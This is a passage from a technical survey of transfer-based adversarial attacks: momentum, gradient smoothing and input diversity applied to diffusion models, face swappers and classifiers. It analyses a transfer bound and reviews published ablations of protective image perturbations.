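Momentum now serves mainly as a baseline and as a component of other attacks. Li and colleagues ran a grid search over input alterations and optimisers to find the strongest attack. The best combination used random noise, patch removal, input diversity, real shifts and a look-ahead form of momentum, and it reduced average target accuracy to 42.42%. Ordinary momentum gave 42.46%, so the look-ahead refinement hardly mattered once the attack altered its inputs. Under the $L_2$ budget, adding ordinary momentum to the same alterations lowered accuracy only from 56.09% to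 55.76%.

Used alone, both methods are far weaker than OPS, the strongest input-based attack in TransferAttack. OPS averaged a 91.2% success rate, compared with 38.3% for momentum and 38.8% for momentum with the kernel. It computes gradients through randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image, the same broad approach that did well in Li and colleagues' controls.

Newer methods are not always better than older ones. When Zhao and colleagues gave five input-alteration attacks the same number of copies, the earliest, input diversity, performed best and shifts came second. In transfer from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, adding noise with 20 copies succeeded on 68.62% of images, compared with 65.38% for input diversity with one copy. Input diversity reached 76.46% when it also used 20. Actually shifting the image therefore remains competitive, while the kernel is mainly useful when the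 target removes fine noise or the attacker can compute only one gradient per step.

Shifts also alter images less visibly than momentum does, as measured by LPIPS. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, the average LPIPS distance between an adversarial image and its original was 0.175 for the plain attack, 0.178 with shifts and 0.290 with momentum. Momentum did better than shifts on FID, with 33.8 for the plain attack, 47.6 for momentum and 54.7 for shifts. Because FID compares whole sets of images, LPIPS is probably the better guide for someone who wants to alter a single photograph without visible damage.

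## Theory: what changes when the loss comes from a generator

The momentum attack was designed for gradients that are exact but too easily lead to images that fool only the surrogate. The translation-invariant attack assumes that an image's gradient stays nearly the same after a small shift. A generator's loss can violate either assumption, depending on whether the attacker uses the encoder, Monte Carlo or chain loss. Chen and colleagues proved a bound on transfer between generative models, but it has no term for momentum or for the translation-invariant attack's kernel. The arguments here about the two methods are therefore inferences from their definitions, with published measurements where these exist.

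### Momentum with random gradients

In a Monte Carlo attack, each step draws a new noise level and noise array, so the gradient is partly random. For one colour value, let $m$ be the average gradient over all possible draws and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a single draw. *Dissecting Adam* (2017), a study of an optimiser for training neural networks, gives the probability that one normally distributed draw has the right sign:

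$$P = \frac12 + \frac12\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\lvert m\rvert}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function from statistics. Only the ratio of $m$ to $\sigma$ matters, as *ZEMA* (2026), a later paper on a related optimiser, points out. Adding up $N$ independent draws multiplies $m$ by $N$ but $\sigma$ only by $\sqrt N$, so the ratio grows by a factor of $\sqrt N$.

If a pixel's gradient has mean 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, a single draw has the right sign 54% of the time. The sum of 100 draws has mean 10 and standard deviation 10, and its sign is right 84% of the time. With $\mu=1$, the accumulated gradient in a momentum attack is such a sum, apart from the normalisation.

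This comparison overstates the benefit, because the plain attack also averages across steps. Over 100 steps, its wrong moves partly cancel its right ones, and the pixel ends on the right side of its starting value about 79% of the time. The momentum attack does no better by this measure. Its 84% figure applies only to the last step, and its early steps depend on only a few draws.

The two attacks differ more in how far they move the pixel. The table compares four ways of using 100 gradients, assuming that the steps add up to the budget and the average gradient stays constant. Net movement is how far the pixel moves in the right direction, on average, after subtracting movement in the wrong direction.

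| Use of 100 gradients | Pixel ends on the right side (%) | Net movement (% of budget) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 plain steps | 79 | 8 |
| 10 plain steps, each averaging 10 draws | 78 | 25 |
| 100 momentum steps, $\mu=1$ | 79 | 48 |
| 1 step, averaging all 100 draws | 84 | 68 |

Momentum thus gives a larger perturbation with about the same proportion of correct signs. Perturbation size also seemed to explain much of momentum's advantage on classifiers. The single step performs best only because the example holds the average gradient constant, whereas in a real model it varies.

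Momentum adds less when the steps are larger. Liang and colleagues took 40 steps of one grey level each, and Chen and colleagues used the same steps with a budget of 8, which eight steps in one direction would use up. Without clipping, 40 plain steps would move the example pixel 3.2 levels in the right direction on average, or 40% of that budget. A smaller decay factor also weakens the averaging, because older draws count for less. At $\mu=0.9$, the accumulated gradient has the right sign at most about 67% of the time, however long the run.

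The expected gain from noise averaging is modest, and it could be smaller if the draws aren't normally distributed, for example because gradients from different noise levels differ in size. But momentum's normalisation prevents the levels with the largest gradients from dominating the sum.

In the usual encoder attack, momentum has no gradient noise to average out, because the loss involves no random draw. Stable Diffusion's encoder is a variational autoencoder, which outputs a mean and a spread for each latent value. An attack that uses the mean gets the same gradient every time for the same image. If it samples the latent instead, the gradient has some noise that momentum can average out. A chain attack has random gradients if it draws new starting noise at each step, but not if it keeps the noise fixed.

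Momentum could still help an encoder attack for the reasons proposed for classifiers, but avoiding overfitting to the surrogate's encoder matters little if the target uses the same one. Many versions of Stable Diffusion share an encoder.

### Shifted images have shifted latents

A classifier should give a photograph of a dog the same label after the dog moves three pixels to the left. This property is called invariance. A generator should instead move its output along with its input, which is called equivariance. With $T_\Delta$ for a shift by $\Delta$ pixels, *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) defines it for networks that change the resolution of an image. For an encoder that shrinks each side eightfold, the condition is

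$$\mathcal{E}(T_\Delta x) = T_{\Delta/8}\,\mathcal{E}(x).$$

The difference matters because Dong and colleagues kept the label $y$ fixed in every term of their objective. An encoder attack uses a target latent instead of a label. Suppose an attack has succeeded completely, so that one row of the latent equals its target, (0, 0, 4, 4). Shifting the image by eight pixels changes the row to (0, 0, 0, 4). The loss against the fixed target rises from 0 to 16, although the attack is just as successful on the shifted image.

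For an exactly equivariant encoder, and ignoring the edges of the image, one can work out what the objective over shifted copies becomes:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\big\lVert \mathcal{E}(T_{ij}x)-z_{targ}\big\rVert_2^2 \;=\; \big\lVert \mathcal{E}(x)-\bar z\big\rVert_2^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad \bar z=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i/8,\,-j/8}\,z_{targ}.$$

This is an ordinary encoder attack with a blurred target. The convolution smooths the target latent but not the gradient. The blur is also slight, because the 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel has a standard deviation of about four pixels, or half a latent position. If the target latent is nearly uniform, as it is for a plain grey picture, blurring hardly changes it.

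An attacker could shift the target along with the image. The loss would then be the same for every shifted copy, so the objective would reduce to the ordinary loss without a kernel, as it does for a perfectly invariant classifier. Shifting the target therefore makes the objective sensible, but it doesn't justify the shortcut.

The Monte Carlo loss has no fixed target, since the denoiser must predict random noise, and shifting that noise doesn't change its distribution. If the encoder and denoiser were both equivariant, the expected loss would therefore stay constant under shifts, and the objective would again reduce to the ordinary one. The chain loss has the same difficulty as the encoder loss, because it compares the edited picture with a fixed image.

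Real encoders are only roughly equivariant. A three-pixel shift in the image corresponds to three eighths of a position in the latent, so the encoder must represent it by changing the values at several positions. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* attributes the errors partly to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a grid appears as false coarser patterns. It measures equivariance by the PSNR between the encoding of a shifted image and the shifted encoding of the original. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, Stable Diffusion's encoder scored 25.07 dB and a redesigned one scored 45.10 dB, a squared error about 100 times smaller.

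In tests, Stable Diffusion's decoder and a full latent diffusion model were highly equivariant only to shifts by whole latent positions, each equal to eight image pixels. The translation-invariant attack's kernel covers shifts of up to seven pixels, so every shifted copy falls between latent positions along at least one axis. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* found that the errors accumulate over denoising steps, which is an additional problem for chain attacks. Shifting a face-generating model's starting noise gave outputs that scored only 12.38 dB against the shifted original output, compared with 28.06 dB for the redesigned model.

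Because of these imperfections, averaging gradients over shifted copies of the image, with the target shifted to match, would favour perturbations that work however the image lines up with the latent grid. That could help if someone crops a picture before editing it. The kernel can't do this, because it computes the gradient at only one alignment.

Smoothing may still help because it acts as a low-pass filter, which is probably why it worked against defences that remove fine noise. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that a denoiser works mainly on coarse structure at high noise levels and on fine detail at low ones. A smooth perturbation might therefore have more effect on edits that start from a heavily noised latent. But smoothing also makes each step less effective on the surrogate, and the encoder may be most sensitive to the fine patterns that the kernel removes. We can't tell from theory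 alone which effect is larger.

### A transfer bound adapted from classifiers

Chen and colleagues' bound concerns the choice of surrogate. It adapts a theorem from *TRS* (2021), a paper on making the classifiers in an ensemble less vulnerable to each other's adversarial images. Let $F$ be the surrogate and $G$ the target, with losses $\mathcal{L}_F$ and $\mathcal{L}_G$. The theorem uses three properties of these models.

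A model is $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient never changes by more than $\beta$ times the distance between two images:

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_1,y)-\nabla \mathcal{L}(x_2,y)\rVert_2 \le \beta\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_2 .$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a smoother model, and $\beta=0$ means the loss is linear. Gradient similarity is the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients at the same image, and $s$ is its lowest value over all images. Risk, written $\gamma_F$ or $\gamma_G$, is the probability that a model fails on an unaltered image.

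Generators don't produce right or wrong outputs, so Chen and colleagues redefined failure by choosing a threshold for each loss, $L_1$ for the surrogate and $L_2$ for the target.

| Ingredient | Classifiers | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The model mislabels a clean image | The loss on a clean image exceeds the threshold |
| Successful attack | The model mislabels the attacked image | The loss on the attacked image exceeds the threshold |
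| Reference $y$ | The correct label | For the denoiser, the true noise; for an editor, the original image |

An image transfers if both losses are within their thresholds before the attack and above them afterwards. Suppose the attack succeeds on the surrogate with probability at least $1-\alpha$, using a perturbation of $L_2$ length at most $\epsilon$. With its terms regrouped, the theorem states that

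$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge \frac{(1-\alpha)\big(c_F-c_G-\epsilon\sqrt{2-2s}\big)-2\alpha\epsilon}{\epsilon-c_G} - (\gamma_F+\gamma_G),$$

where

$$c_F=\min_x \frac{L_1-\mathcal{L}_F(x)-\beta\epsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_F(x)\rVert_2}, \qquad c_G=\max_x \frac{L_2-\mathcal{L}_G(x)+\beta\epsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_G(x)\rVert_2}.$$

The proof bounds how far the perturbation extends along each model's gradient. Smoothness means that curvature can change the loss by at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$, so a perturbation that raises the surrogate's loss above $L_1$ must extend at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient. The unit vectors along the two gradients are at most $\sqrt{2-2s}$ apart, so the perturbation extends at least $c_F-\epsilon\sqrt{2-2s}$ along the target's gradient. If this lower bound is more than $c_G$, the target's loss must also cross its threshold.

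The guaranteed transfer rate falls when the attack fails more often on the surrogate (a higher $\alpha$) or when there are more errors on clean images (higher risks). It rises when the gradients are more similar. It also rises when the surrogate is smoother, because a smaller $\beta$ gives a larger $c_F$. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker should prefer smooth surrogates.

### Noise levels as separate surrogates

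This advice can apply even to a single generator, because the denoiser takes the noise level $t$ as an input and Chen and colleagues treat $t$ as part of the model's weights. A denoiser with 1,000 noise levels therefore counts as 1,000 surrogates. AdvDM picks one of them at random at each step, and the target is the complete editing process. An attacker can instead pick only from the smoothest surrogates, without any extra computation.

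In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Chen and colleagues' measure of smoothness improved as the noise level rose. In version 2.1, it was much worse at every noise level. They therefore predicted that high noise levels would give better attacks on images crafted with the older versions, and their image-editing experiments largely confirmed this.

Their view also suggests another role for momentum. If each noise level is a separate surrogate, a Monte Carlo attack is an ensemble attack that uses one surrogate per step, and momentum combines the gradients from all the surrogates used so far. On classifiers, attacking several surrogates together greatly improved transfer. The benefit may be smaller here, because the attack without momentum also uses all the surrogates, and neighbouring noise levels of one denoiser are probably much more alike than separately trained classifiers.

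### How far the bound supports the advice

A lower bound on the transfer rate guarantees only a minimum, so raising the bound does not necessarily raise the rate itself, especially if the bound starts far below it.

The bound is very loose. Even with the favourable values $\epsilon=1$, $\alpha=0.05$, $c_F=0.9$, $c_G=0.2$ and both risks equal to 0.05, the theorem guarantees a transfer rate of only 23% when the gradient similarity is 0.95. When the similarity is 0.8, the bound is −14%, which guarantees nothing.

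An even simpler check is to use the same model as both surrogate and target, with the same loss and threshold. Every image that works on the surrogate then works on the target. But $c_F$ takes the lowest value over all images and subtracts the curvature term, while $c_G$ takes the highest and adds it, so $c_F$ can't exceed $c_G$. The bound is therefore zero or negative even though transfer is certain.

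Random gradients make a positive bound even harder to get. For any attack that sometimes succeeds, $c_F$ is below $\epsilon$, and $c_G$ is positive if the target handles at least one clean image properly. The bound can then be positive only if $s$ is above 0.5. With the Monte Carlo loss, $s$ is the lowest similarity over all images and noise draws. If every colour value behaved like the pixel with mean 0.1 and noise 1, the gradient from a single draw would have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the surrogate's average gradient. Averaging 100 draws would raise this to 0.71, but the surrogate's average gradient would still have to match the target's.

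The theorem also measures perturbations by $L_2$ length, whereas these attacks limit the change to each colour value. Chen and colleagues note that the conversion is simple, but the resulting length can be large. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a limit of 8 grey levels allows an $L_2$ length of about 28. The curvature term $\beta\epsilon^2/2$ is then about $390\beta$, so even a small $\beta$ could make the guarantee useless.

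Another difficulty is that Chen and colleagues didn't measure $\beta$. They considered estimating it from second derivatives, but found this too computationally demanding for latent diffusion models. Instead, they measured the average size of the gradient, citing *TRS* for the claim that gradient size bounds smoothness.

Gradient size and $\beta$ can differ widely. The loss $100x$ has a gradient of 100 everywhere but $\beta=0$, while $0.01\sin(100x)$ has a gradient of at most 1 but $\beta=100$. *TRS* notes that small gradients at the data points don't ensure smoothness around them. In its tests on handwritten digits, an ensemble trained with a penalty on gradients at the data points kept 30.2% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 85.1% when the penalty was on the largest gradient in each point's neighbourhood.

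For a denoiser, gradient size also depends on the noise level. The noised latent contains the image's encoding multiplied by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and the chain rule multiplies the gradient by the same factor. At high noise levels this factor is close to 0, so the gradient would shrink even if the denoiser responded to its input in the same way at every level. Scale alone brings no advantage in the theorem, because multiplying a loss and its threshold by a constant multiplies $\beta$ and the gradient by the same constant and leaves $c_F$ unchanged.

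Making a surrogate smoother may also make its gradients less similar to the target's. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied why a little adversarial training makes a classifier a better surrogate and a lot makes it a worse one. As adversarial training increased, smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to the targets kept falling. They also compared other training methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with DenseNet-121 as the target and a budget of 4. Attacks made on an ordinary surrogate fooled the target on 70.7% of images. A surrogate trained to have small input gradients was smoother, but its success rate was only 63.7%. One trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat minima in weight space, reached 88.5%.

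*TRS* also proved an upper bound on transfer between classifiers, which falls as the models become smoother. Smoothness therefore makes transfer easier to predict from gradient similarity, and it can limit transfer between models with dissimilar gradients, which is what *TRS* used it for. An attacker who follows Chen and colleagues' advice also needs a surrogate whose gradients resemble those of the editing process.

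The theorem can't rank update rules because its guarantee depends only on the perturbation's maximum length and success rate on the surrogate. A momentum attack and a plain attack that match on both have the same guarantee. But on classifiers, momentum improved transfer even when both attacks fooled the surrogate on every image.

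## Direct tests of momentum, shifts and input diversity on image-producing models

Only experiments can show whether momentum, smoothing or input diversity helps an attack on a generator. The most informative experiment is a direct test, in which a researcher runs an attack once with the component and once without it, keeping the loss, surrogate, budget and number of steps the same. The researcher then tests both sets of images on a generator that wasn't used to make them. Many papers use momentum or input diversity but don't run the attack without it, so their results can't show what it contributed.

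Direct tests are rare. No known published experiment measures how adding momentum, the translation-invariant kernel or input diversity changes the results of an encoder, Monte Carlo or chain attack on a latent diffusion model. One may exist, particularly for video models or transformer-based editors. The nearest evidence comes from face-swapping programs, older face editors and an edge detector.

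### Protective perturbations for diffusion models

Research on protective perturbations has mostly kept the plain iterative attack and changed the loss. *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* (2024) describes earlier protections as PGD and uses the same signed gradient steps. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) also describes the usual method as a separate PGD search for every image. It replaces that search with a diffusion model trained once to produce perturbations, rather than improving the search's update rule.

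*Anti-Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. Its method is meant to protect photographs from editing and from fine-tuning, in which someone trains a generator further on a few pictures of one person. The method runs for five rounds. Each round adjusts a text description to fit the image, takes ten attack steps of 0.002 within a budget of 0.05 (about 13 on the 0–255 scale), and then trains the U-Net on the protected image to imitate what someone misusing it would do. The attack steps follow only the sign of the current gradient. Zheng and colleagues say they chose PGD because it is convenient and efficient.

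Their ablation covers the text adjustment and an extra loss term that disturbs the model's attention to the prompt. Together these raised the share of generated pictures without a detectable face from 50% to 62%. They did not vary the update rule. Momentum would have required storing one more array but computing no more gradients, so computational demands can't explain its absence. Unlike with a fixed classifier, the accumulated gradient would combine gradients from successive versions of the U-Net, which might help as an ensemble does or might just preserve outdated directions.

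### A smoothing kernel against diffusion-based face swappers

The closest thing to a direct test on diffusion models is an ablation in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*. A face swapper transfers the identity of the person in a source photograph to the person in a target photograph. The paper's attack, AIR, alters the source photograph so that the swapped picture no longer resembles the source person.

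AIR relights the face by adjusting seven lighting coefficients and adds an ordinary perturbation with a budget of 0.02, or about 5 on the 0–255 scale. Neither step uses a face swapper. The attack computes its loss with eight face-recognition networks, each of which turns a face into a list of numbers that describes its identity. It lowers the cosine similarity between the lists for the original and altered photographs.

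AIR also smooths the gradient with a kernel that varies from place to place. Before scaling, the weight at a distance of $D$ pixels from the centre is

$$\tilde w(D) = \frac{\lvert G\rvert D + 1}{D+1},$$

where $D$ is the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances and $\lvert G\rvert$, between 0 and 1, measures how sharply the photograph changes at that point. At the sharpest edge $\lvert G\rvert=1$, every weight is 1, and the kernel is uniform. On smooth skin $\lvert G\rvert$ is near 0, and the weight falls to a half at one pixel from the centre and a quarter at three.

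The researchers tested 1,000 source photographs on three swappers built on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator, and two built on diffusion models. An attack counted as successful if a face-recognition network shown the swapped picture no longer ranked the right person first among the 1,000. The table gives success rates in %.

| Face swapper | No attack | Relighting only | Perturbation and kernel, no relighting | Both changes, no kernel | Both changes, with kernel |
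|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaGAN | 1.6 | 53.6 | 44.4 | 16.3 | 79.6 |
| SimSwap | 0.7 | 52.3 | 21.1 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| FaceShifter | 0.9 | 49.6 | 36.6 | 9.4 | 81.1 |
| DiffSwap (diffusion) | 44.8 | 72.6 | 88.7 | 68.1 | 97.0 |
| Diffface (diffusion) | 0.9 | 50.8 | 46.2 | 19.6 | 90.2 |

The last two columns differ only in whether the attack used the kernel. The kernel raised the success rate by 29 points on DiffSwap and by 71 on Diffface, far more than smoothing did on undefended classifiers. DiffSwap often fails to preserve identity even without an attack, so the kernel had less room to raise the success rate there. On Diffface, the kernel also lowered the similarity between the source and swapped faces from 78.7 to 7.1, as scored from 0 to 100 by Amazon's commercial face-matching service.

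But without the kernel, relighting plus a perturbation did worse than relighting alone on all five swappers. The researchers suggest that the unsmoothed perturbation gets stuck in local optima. Another possibility is that it quickly fools the eight recognition networks, so the attack makes fewer of the lighting changes that would have transferred. Either way, part of the kernel's gain comes from undoing the harm that the perturbation did to the relighting. The experiment did not test a perturbation with neither relighting nor kernel, which would have separated the two effects.

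The kernel also differs from the one in the original translation-invariant attack, although it may work about as well. With the original kernel, the same recognition networks and the same budget, the success rates without relighting were 43.1% on MegaGAN, 43.2% on SimSwap and 27.5% on FaceShifter. The adaptive kernel did much worse on SimSwap and somewhat better on FaceShifter. The researchers did not try the original kernel on the two diffusion swappers, so no known experiment isolates its effect on a diffusion model.

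Another limit is that AIR was designed to mislead the module the swappers use to extract the source person's identity, and this module is much like a recognition network. AIR smooths the gradient of a recognition network, and the perturbation has to transfer mainly to another network of the same kind. The denoiser still works normally but generates the wrong person because it receives the wrong identity. The result is good evidence that smoothing can protect a face against a diffusion-based swapper, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of applying a kernel to the gradient of an encoder or denoiser.

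The same paper gives a practical reason why tests on diffusion surrogates are scarce. Diffusion-based swappers often take more than 50 denoising steps, and backpropagating through all of them uses a lot of memory and may make the gradient vanish or explode. The researchers therefore used only GAN-based swappers as surrogates for the earlier attacks in their comparison, even when the target was a diffusion model.

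### Momentum and input diversity against face-editing GANs

Attacks on face editors began with standard gradient methods. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) adapted FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD, without momentum, to GANs that change hair colour, age or expression. With full access to each model, it measured how far the attacks moved the edited image from the edit the model would otherwise have produced. Taking 20 steps instead of one raised the share of disrupted edits from 21% to 100% on CycleGAN, converting between horses and zebras, and from 0% to 34.9% on GANimation, an expression editor. Starting from a random point, as PGD does, made little difference.

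Ruiz and colleagues did use an idea related to input diversity. To cover whichever edit someone requests, one of their attacks uses a different edit at each step, and another adds up the losses for all the edits. Both attacks vary the requested edit but leave the image's position and size unchanged.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CMUA-Watermark*, did compare attacks with and without momentum. They wanted a single perturbation that would protect any face from four editors, and they computed it from 128 photographs. Among their baselines are all four combinations of momentum and input diversity, adapted to the same task of finding one perturbation for every face. An edit counts as disrupted when the picture changes by more than a set amount inside the region that the editor normally alters. These are the success rates in %:

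| Attack | StarGAN | AGGAN | AttGAN | HiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 67.6 | 99.8 | 21.3 | 0.3 |
| With momentum | 100.0 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| With input diversity | 2.8 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| With both | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Momentum made the attack on StarGAN completely reliable, but the attack had almost no effect on AttGAN or HiSD. Huang and colleagues concluded that such attacks over-optimise for one or two models and do very poorly on the rest. The score on AttGAN fell from 21.3% with the plain attack to 2.0% with momentum. This drop may be very weak evidence that momentum made the problem worse, because PGD, which is nearly the same as the plain attack, scored only 1.5% on AttGAN.

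Input diversity without momentum failed on every model, although it works on classifiers. It may have failed because resizing the input but not the reference picture misaligns the two, which makes the loss large whatever the perturbation does. Shifted copies cause the same misalignment in an encoder attack with a fixed target. Adding momentum made the attack work again on StarGAN and AGGAN, perhaps by averaging the gradients over many random sizes.

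Huang and colleagues also reported FID, but the values for input diversity with and without momentum are identical to four decimal places on all four models. That can't be right, because one attack disrupted 2.8% of StarGAN's edits and the other disrupted all of them, so those values are best ignored.

Their own method attacks the editors one after another, with a separately tuned step size for each, and blends each new perturbation into a running average. With PGD as its basic step, it succeeded on 87.1% of AttGAN's edits and on at least 99.9% of edits by the other three. Replacing PGD with the momentum attack lowered the AttGAN figure to 82.0% and changed the others by at most 0.1 points. The running average may already provide the benefit of momentum. These comparisons are controlled, but each perturbation was crafted and scored on the same four editors, so the results don't measure how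 well the attack transfers to new models.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind the momentum attack, tested transfer to an unseen target in *Restricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Against DeepFake Face Swapping*. Their surrogate was an autoencoder that only learned to reconstruct faces. The target was the original DeepFake program, which encodes a face and decodes it as someone else's. They crafted images on the autoencoder without querying the program, using a budget of 0.03 (about 8 on the 0–255 scale), and then gave the images to the program.

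They measured disruption with SSIM, a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures, and BRISQUE, which estimates a picture's distortion without comparing it to a reference. A lower SSIM between the swaps made from the clean and attacked photographs indicates more disruption, as does a higher BRISQUE.

| Attack | SSIM between the two swaps | BRISQUE of the attacked swap | SSIM between the altered photograph and its original |
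|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.68 | – |
| FGSM | 0.811 | 38.33 | 0.953 |
| PGD | 0.788 | 40.74 | 0.947 |
| Input diversity (DIM) | 0.756 | 44.82 | 0.952 |
| Translation-invariant (TIM) | 0.760 | 44.17 | 0.950 |

Both classifier techniques disrupted this unseen generator's output more than PGD did. If disruption is measured as one minus SSIM, it was about 15% higher than PGD's with input diversity and about 13% higher with the translation-invariant attack. The altered photographs were also slightly closer to their originals than PGD's were, so a more visible perturbation can't explain the gain.

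The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of input diversity or the kernel. DIM normally includes momentum, and the translation-invariant attack often does too. The researchers didn't test momentum alone, so it might account for both gains. They also resized and randomly transformed every attacked photograph before the swap. Input diversity prepares a perturbation for such changes, so it could have helped the perturbation survive them without improving transfer between the two models.

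PGD did better than FGSM here, whereas on classifiers the plain iterative attack usually transferred worse than the single-step one. Overfitting to the surrogate may be less of a problem when both models reproduce faces, but it had not disappeared. The paper's own attack trains a network to produce perturbations, then moves each result away from the image that suits the autoencoder best. That adjustment lowered the SSIM between swaps from 0.761 to 0.731, which was better than any attack in the table.

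More recent work on face manipulation has not filled the gap. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (Baek, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares seven protections on eight generators, three of them diffusion-based. It includes plain PGD but has no separate entry for momentum, the translation-invariant kernel or input diversity. It also reports that the strongest results on a known generator often signal overfitting.

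### An edge detector that uses momentum throughout

Some networks produce images but are not generators in the usual sense. In *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, Cosgrove and Yuille (2019) attacked HED, a convolutional network that gives each pixel a probability of lying on an edge. All their attacks used momentum with a decay factor of 0.5, ten steps of size 2 and a perturbation budget of 16. On 200 test photographs, HED's accuracy score fell from 0.775 to 0.545, and to 0.312 when the attack aimed for an inverted edge map, with edges and non-edges swapped.

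Cosgrove and Yuille added input diversity when they tested whether attacks on the edge detector transferred to classifiers. An attack that tried to create edges everywhere reduced VGG16's accuracy from 71.3% to 14.3%. ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 40 points and ResNet-152's by 34. When they shuffled the pixels of the perturbation, the drop disappeared, so the effect depended on the perturbation's structure and not just its size.

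The momentum attack clearly works when the loss covers a whole output image instead of one label. But it wasn't compared with the same attack without momentum, so we can't tell whether momentum helped. The two attacks that transferred best to classifiers both used input diversity, which is weak evidence that input diversity helps transfer. The fall on VGG16 is less surprising than it looks, because HED has the same architecture and started from VGG16's weights. The attacks were transferred from an image-producing network to classifiers, while someone protecting a photograph needs the reverse.

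### Images crafted on classifiers and given to generators

No known test takes images made with the momentum attack on an ordinary ImageNet classifier and feeds them to Stable Diffusion. The AIR experiments come closest, because face-recognition networks resemble classifiers much more than they resemble generators. They also compare success rates (in %) for the two kinds of surrogate, using the original translation-invariant kernel each time.

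| Target | Crafted on recognition networks, budget 0.02 | Crafted on two other face swappers, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| MegaGAN | 43.1 | 44.7 |
| SimSwap | 43.2 | 12.3 |
| FaceShifter | 27.5 | 26.1 |

With less than half the budget, recognition networks did about as well as face swappers on two targets and much better on the third. Adding face swappers to AIR's surrogates lowered its success on Diffface from 90.2% to 62.1%. Evidently, a surrogate that resembles the vulnerable part of the target can be more useful than a complete model of the same type as the target. This probably doesn't extend to a general-purpose editor such as Stable Diffusion, which has no separate face-recognition module.

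When an attribute editor based on StarGAN was given AIR's images, a recognition network judged the output to have the wrong identity in 48.8% of cases, compared with none for an attack designed for that editor. However, an attribute editor copies most of its input, so some of the perturbation may have passed through the editor and caused the recognition network's error. Relighting a face could have a similar effect.

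### Generators used to fool classifiers

In two papers that combine diffusion models with adversarial images, the target is a classifier, although the attacks are easy to mistake for attacks on a generator.

In *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*, Haque, Li and colleagues (2024) begin with a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a hamster". They adjust the numerical representation of the class word until Stable Diffusion draws a picture that still looks like a hamster but is mislabeled by a classifier. In a second phase, they apply the momentum attack to the finished picture's pixels, as they would to a photograph, using the classifier's gradient. The combined method reached a misclassification rate of 79%, which they describe as a 35% improvement on the method they built on.

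The momentum update is the 2017 algorithm, applied to a synthetic picture to attack a classifier whose parameters the attacker knows. Stable Diffusion plays no part in that update. The generator worked as intended throughout, and nobody fed the altered picture back into it. The 35% does not measure the effect of momentum, because the earlier method lacks the second phase entirely. A fair test would compare the second phase with and without momentum.

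DiffAttack, the method in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), perturbs a photograph's latent and uses the diffusion model to turn the result back into an image. The diffusion model also serves as an implicit surrogate, on the assumption that a change that disrupts its interpretation of the image will mislead other networks. In one ablation, the researchers removed the diffusion model and perturbed the pixels directly, much as I-FGSM does. The version with the diffusion model transferred better to both ordinary and defended classifiers, even without the loss term meant to improve transfer.

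This ablation isolates how much a diffusion model helps in making adversarial images. It varies neither momentum nor a kernel, and its score counts classifier errors. An image could score very well and still be edited by Stable Diffusion with no visible damage to the result.

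## Experiments on transfer between diffusion models

Several groups have crafted protective perturbations on one diffusion model and tested them on another. Their results show which differences between surrogate and target weaken an attack. The experiments also test choosing a smoother surrogate and looking for flat maxima, two ideas from research on classifiers. Almost all the groups kept the plain iterative attack, so their results can't show whether momentum or gradient smoothing improves transfer.

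### Between versions of Stable Diffusion

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* tests the most pairings of surrogate and target. It uses each of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and InstructPix2Pix in both roles, on 100 photographs with five prompts each. The strongest attack pushes the outputs of the denoiser's convolutional residual blocks as far as possible from their values for the clean photograph. It runs for 15 steps within a perturbation budget of 0.1, or about 25 on the 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

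Changing the prompt did not weaken this attack. On version 1.5, the edits had a CLIP score of 29.89 under the prompt used to craft the attack and 28.27 under a different one. The PSNR against the clean edit barely changed, from 11.82 to 11.92. However, the prompts for each photograph described similar scenes with the same main objects, so the test is weak evidence about very different prompts.

Changing the model had a much larger effect. The table gives the CLIP scores of the edits, where a lower score means a worse match with the prompt.

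| Image given to the editor | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 34.54 | 34.74 | 32.03 | 34.45 |
| Random noise added | 34.05 | 34.18 | 31.77 | 33.98 |
| Crafted on version 1.4 | 30.93 | 31.40 | 29.13 | 33.70 |
| Crafted on version 1.5 | 29.73 | 29.89 | 28.48 | 33.30 |
| Crafted on version 2.1 | 33.85 | 33.94 | 27.98 | 33.90 |
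| Crafted on InstructPix2Pix | 34.08 | 34.02 | 30.52 | 31.65 |

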